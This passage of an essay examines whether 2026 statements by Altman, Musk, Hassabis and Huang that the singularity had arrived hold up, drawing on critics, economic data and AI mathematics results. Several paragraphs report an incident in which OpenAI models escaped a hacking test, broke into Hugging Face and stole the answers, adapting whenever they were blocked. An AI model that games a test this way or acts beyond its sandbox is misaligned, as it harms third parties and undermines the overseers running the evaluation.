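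Hassabis expects ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, over a decade instead of a century. "Impact" has no unit, so the forecast can be read in different ways. Suppose an industrial century multiplies output by four. Ten times that effect could mean a 40-fold rise, which over a decade is 45 percent growth a year. It could also mean ten times as many doublings, in which case output would quadruple every year. Both rates are far above the 20 percent at which Nordhaus would declare an economic singularity. On Hassabis's timetable, most of the effect is still to come, yet he finds it astounding that economists still ask where AI is in the output figures.

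Marcus called "foothills" the safer claim. It is safer largely because nothing that happened in 2026 could refute it.

### Musk: from abundance to superhuman skill

Musk had said in January that "we have entered the technological singularity". LaPresse (2026) reports that he compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return, and expected exponential improvement in AI to bring extraordinary abundance. About two weeks later, at Davos, he predicted that AI would be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026 or in 2027, according to PPC Land. So he thought the singularity had begun before AI reached that level.

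On 31 January he described Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another, as "the very early stages of the singularity". Fortune (2026) reports that he added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. Energy use can at least be measured. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶, so reaching a billionth would take roughly 14 doublings, or about 500 years at 2 percent growth a year.

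His best-known statement, "We are in the Singularity", came on 22 July. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the statement was a reply to a post about recent advances in AI, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and stolen the answers from Hugging Face's database. Musk repeated the claim within days, adding that "AI is already superhuman at many things", according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 1, 2026* (2026).

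That addition is the best clue to what he meant in July. It is true, but it describes a level of ability in some fields and doesn't imply acceleration. Calculators, for example, have been superhuman at arithmetic for decades. Musk's dates also deserve little weight because, as Electrek (2026) points out, he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

### Altman: one smooth curve, then a moment

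Altman spoke on *Relentless*, an interview podcast. *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026) lists the episode as an almost 70-minute conversation about how to start a startup, released on 25 July. That was three days after Musk's post, but The Week reports a gap of a few weeks, and Shivam describes Musk as endorsing Altman's view, which implies that Altman spoke first.

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said. "This is the moment." He expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEo Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but he doesn't mention self-improvement in any of the remarks it quotes. He also said that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment half-seriously at lunch, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that those conversations were about superintelligence. He may have meant superintelligence, a feedback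 loop of self-improvement, or simply a turning point in history.

His June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" is much more specific. It described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Altman distinguished from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved. It also described a second, financial loop. As Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises it, the value people expect from AI pays for data centres, which make AI more powerful and so more valuable. The two loops are early forms of Forethought's software and chip-production loops. Altman also forecast, according to Fortune (2025), that systems able to produce novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did.

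The essay says that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve", as quoted in Maginative's *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made the same observation to Live Science, but as an objection. He said that the curve looking steep ahead is no sign that we have reached a critical point.

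Seth's objection is right, and it applies more to Altman's July remark than to the essay. In 2025 Altman wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", which fits a smooth curve. In 2026 he said that the moment had come, but a smooth exponential has no such moment. His claim would require growth faster than exponential, or some threshold that AI had just crossed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* notes that neither he nor Hassabis named a threshold that would settle the question.

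### Huang: general AI without a singularity

In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang how long it would be before an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows that he was using a low standard. Because Fridman had not said the company must last, Huang counted an app that a few billion people used for 50 cents and soon forgot. He put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Other definitions of AGI are much stricter, and *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) cites research papers that conclude AGI has not arrived.

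On 6 September Huang wrote on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. This time he gave no definition of AGI, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, and Huang plainly does.

Between these two statements, Huang dismissed talk of the singularity. Daily News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Urges Industry to Stop Scaring Public* reports that he grouped it with predictions of mass unemployment and the idea that we live in a simulation, as inventions that frighten people. He objected to the effect of such talk and offered no technical argument against a feedback loop.

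The table applies the test of quantity, growth and break to each speaker.

| Statement | What grows | How it grows | What breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman, June 2025 | AI research and investment | Exponentially, on one smooth curve | Nothing at any single moment |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI ability, through better algorithms, chips and data | Exponentially | A point of no return, then abundance |
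| Hassabis, May 2026 | The impact of technology on society | Ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution | A new human era from about 2030 |
| Musk, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Machines are superhuman at many things |
| Altman, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | "The moment" has come |
| Huang, March and September 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable | General AI exists |

Only Altman's essay clearly describes a self-improvement loop like Good's. Hassabis's forecast, and perhaps Musk's talk of abundance, implies an economic singularity. Huang's claim and Musk's remark about superhuman skill could be true even if AI never improved again.

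### Critics who accept the progress

Many critics agreed that AI was advancing very fast but objected to the word "singularity." "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told Business Insider in an interview collected by Shivam. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed his own claim. Only a month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028.

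That forecast now looks cautious, at least for the industry as a whole, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI in October. Russell's conclusion still holds, because METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions on its own.

Nick Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole to show that people might enter it without noticing. His horizon, like Musk's, marks a point of no return, while Vinge's marks a limit on prediction. The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks ordinary daily life rules out a singularity, but it doesn't show that nobody could know one had begun. A traveller who had measured the black hole's mass and distance could calculate the moment of crossing without feeling anything. For an intelligence explosion, the corresponding quantities are the returns to research and the delays in the loop, which nobody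 has measured precisely.

Bostrom himself saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because today's models do not keep learning after training. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney raised a similar objection in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026). They argue that AI cannot yet learn while in use or make itself smarter, as summarised in University of Sydney (2026). This limits what one model can do, but a model that has stopped learning can still help build a better successor, which is all that Good's loop requires of it.

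The economist Basil Halperin looked for signs of a singularity in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. His rule of thumb, Roytburg reports, is that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about one point to real rates, so growth of 10 percent would push them to around 10 percent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres. But long-term Treasury yields have fallen by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases, according to a paper by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which suggests investors were disappointed. Halperin expects a boom over the next five years with double the speed and force of the dot-com years, but he does not count that as a singularity.

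His test applies only to the economic sense of "singularity", and it measures what investors expect. It may also miss a boom they expect, because in Wachter and Wachter's model the prospect of a boom hardly raises safe interest rates.

In July, more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research starts to compound faster than institutions can follow. They avoided the question of whether the singularity had begun. Their position is more useful than either answer because it identifies what to watch for.

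### Marcus's ten tasks and the mathematics of 2026

Marcus disputed more of the facts. He pointed out that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI had quietly rehired people, and that abundance had not arrived. Both points fit the weak productivity figures. He also judged today's AI by Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, using ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, AI could do at most two of them.

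One of the ten is to make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and events there have moved quickly. Days before Musk's July post, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939, according to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 20, 2026* (2026). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space at each point. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. Claude found a map that meets this condition but sends three different points to the same point, so no map can undo it. The Innermost Loop also reports that by the end of July, an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems, each open for more than a decade, for under $2,000. Astra also wrote each argument in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

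According to Shivam, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "It is a big day" after the Jacobian result was checked. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so these results don't strictly complete Marcus's task, but they suggest the task is within reach.

Machines are still a long way from meeting Good's definition, because it covers every intellectual activity. In September Halperin described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

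The proofs don't show a runaway loop either. They show that AI has become extraordinarily good at mathematics, but a result about polynomial maps does not make the next model better or quicker to build. Evidence for a loop has to be about how fast AI improves, and it is easy to misread. Shivam reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model and 73 to the one after that. Each gap was about 40 percent as long as the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29 days, 12 days, 5 days and so on, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within 49 days. Instead, the gap averaged about 60 days across 2026. The gaps also depend on when companies choose to release a model and what they call it.

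Tom's Hardware errs in the other direction by treating OpenAI's total bill for running its models, which quadrupled in 2025, as evidence against an intelligence explosion. The article argues that an explosion should yield more ability per unit of computing, but a total bill rises with the number of users, even if each unit of ability gets cheaper. It also reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, matched GPT-5.6 on a security test for less money when given three attempts.

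### From fast progress to "awakening"

The break-in at Hugging Face did the most to shift the discussion from the pace of change to machine minds. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 22, 2026* (2026) reports that one observer marvelled that the model had "wanted" to beat the test so badly that it hacked reality instead. James Barrat, who writes about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman that the singularity had come and cited the break-in as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Hassabis had made a similar shift earlier in July. The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 14, 2026* (2026) reports that he repeated his line about the foothills and said that people had "found a way to make sand think".

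Several critics replied on the same terms. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would include AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, and that neither had happened. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything". Riemer and Peter argued that because these systems talk like humans, people imagine that they have minds, and a security failure starts to "sound like an awakening".

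That is a good warning about minds, but it doesn't address the claim about pace. None of the four senses of "singularity" requires a machine with goals of its own. AI systems that did only what people told them could still speed up AI research or make the economy grow ten times faster. So Agrawal could be right about machines' goals and Altman could still be right about the singularity. The escape doesn't support Altman either, because it has no bearing on whether progress is accelerating.

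The incident does show that the models were skilled and poorly controlled. They found and exploited a flaw that nobody had known about. Shivam reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 separate actions over several days, and that the models had a foothold outside OpenAI's own systems and changed tactics whenever a route was blocked. Some critics played down both the skill and the poor control. The computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told Live Science that the logs showed "script kiddie automation", meaning crude attacks with ready-made tools, and Marcus called the incident a drill because a person at OpenAI had started it. Crowcroft and Marcus were more convincing when they said that ordinary precautions would have prevented it.

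Crowcroft also accused the industry of deliberately confusing the singularity with AGI and with uploading human minds to computers. He gave no evidence that the confusion is deliberate, but it is common. Riemer and Peter trace part of it to the belief that people and machines are climbing a single ladder of intelligence, on which machines are about to overtake us. They reject this belief because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a strong objection to Musk's forecast of a date when AI becomes "smarter" than any human. It is a weaker objection to Good, who avoided the problem by requiring his machine to be better at everything, and it does not affect Hassabis's forecast about the economy.
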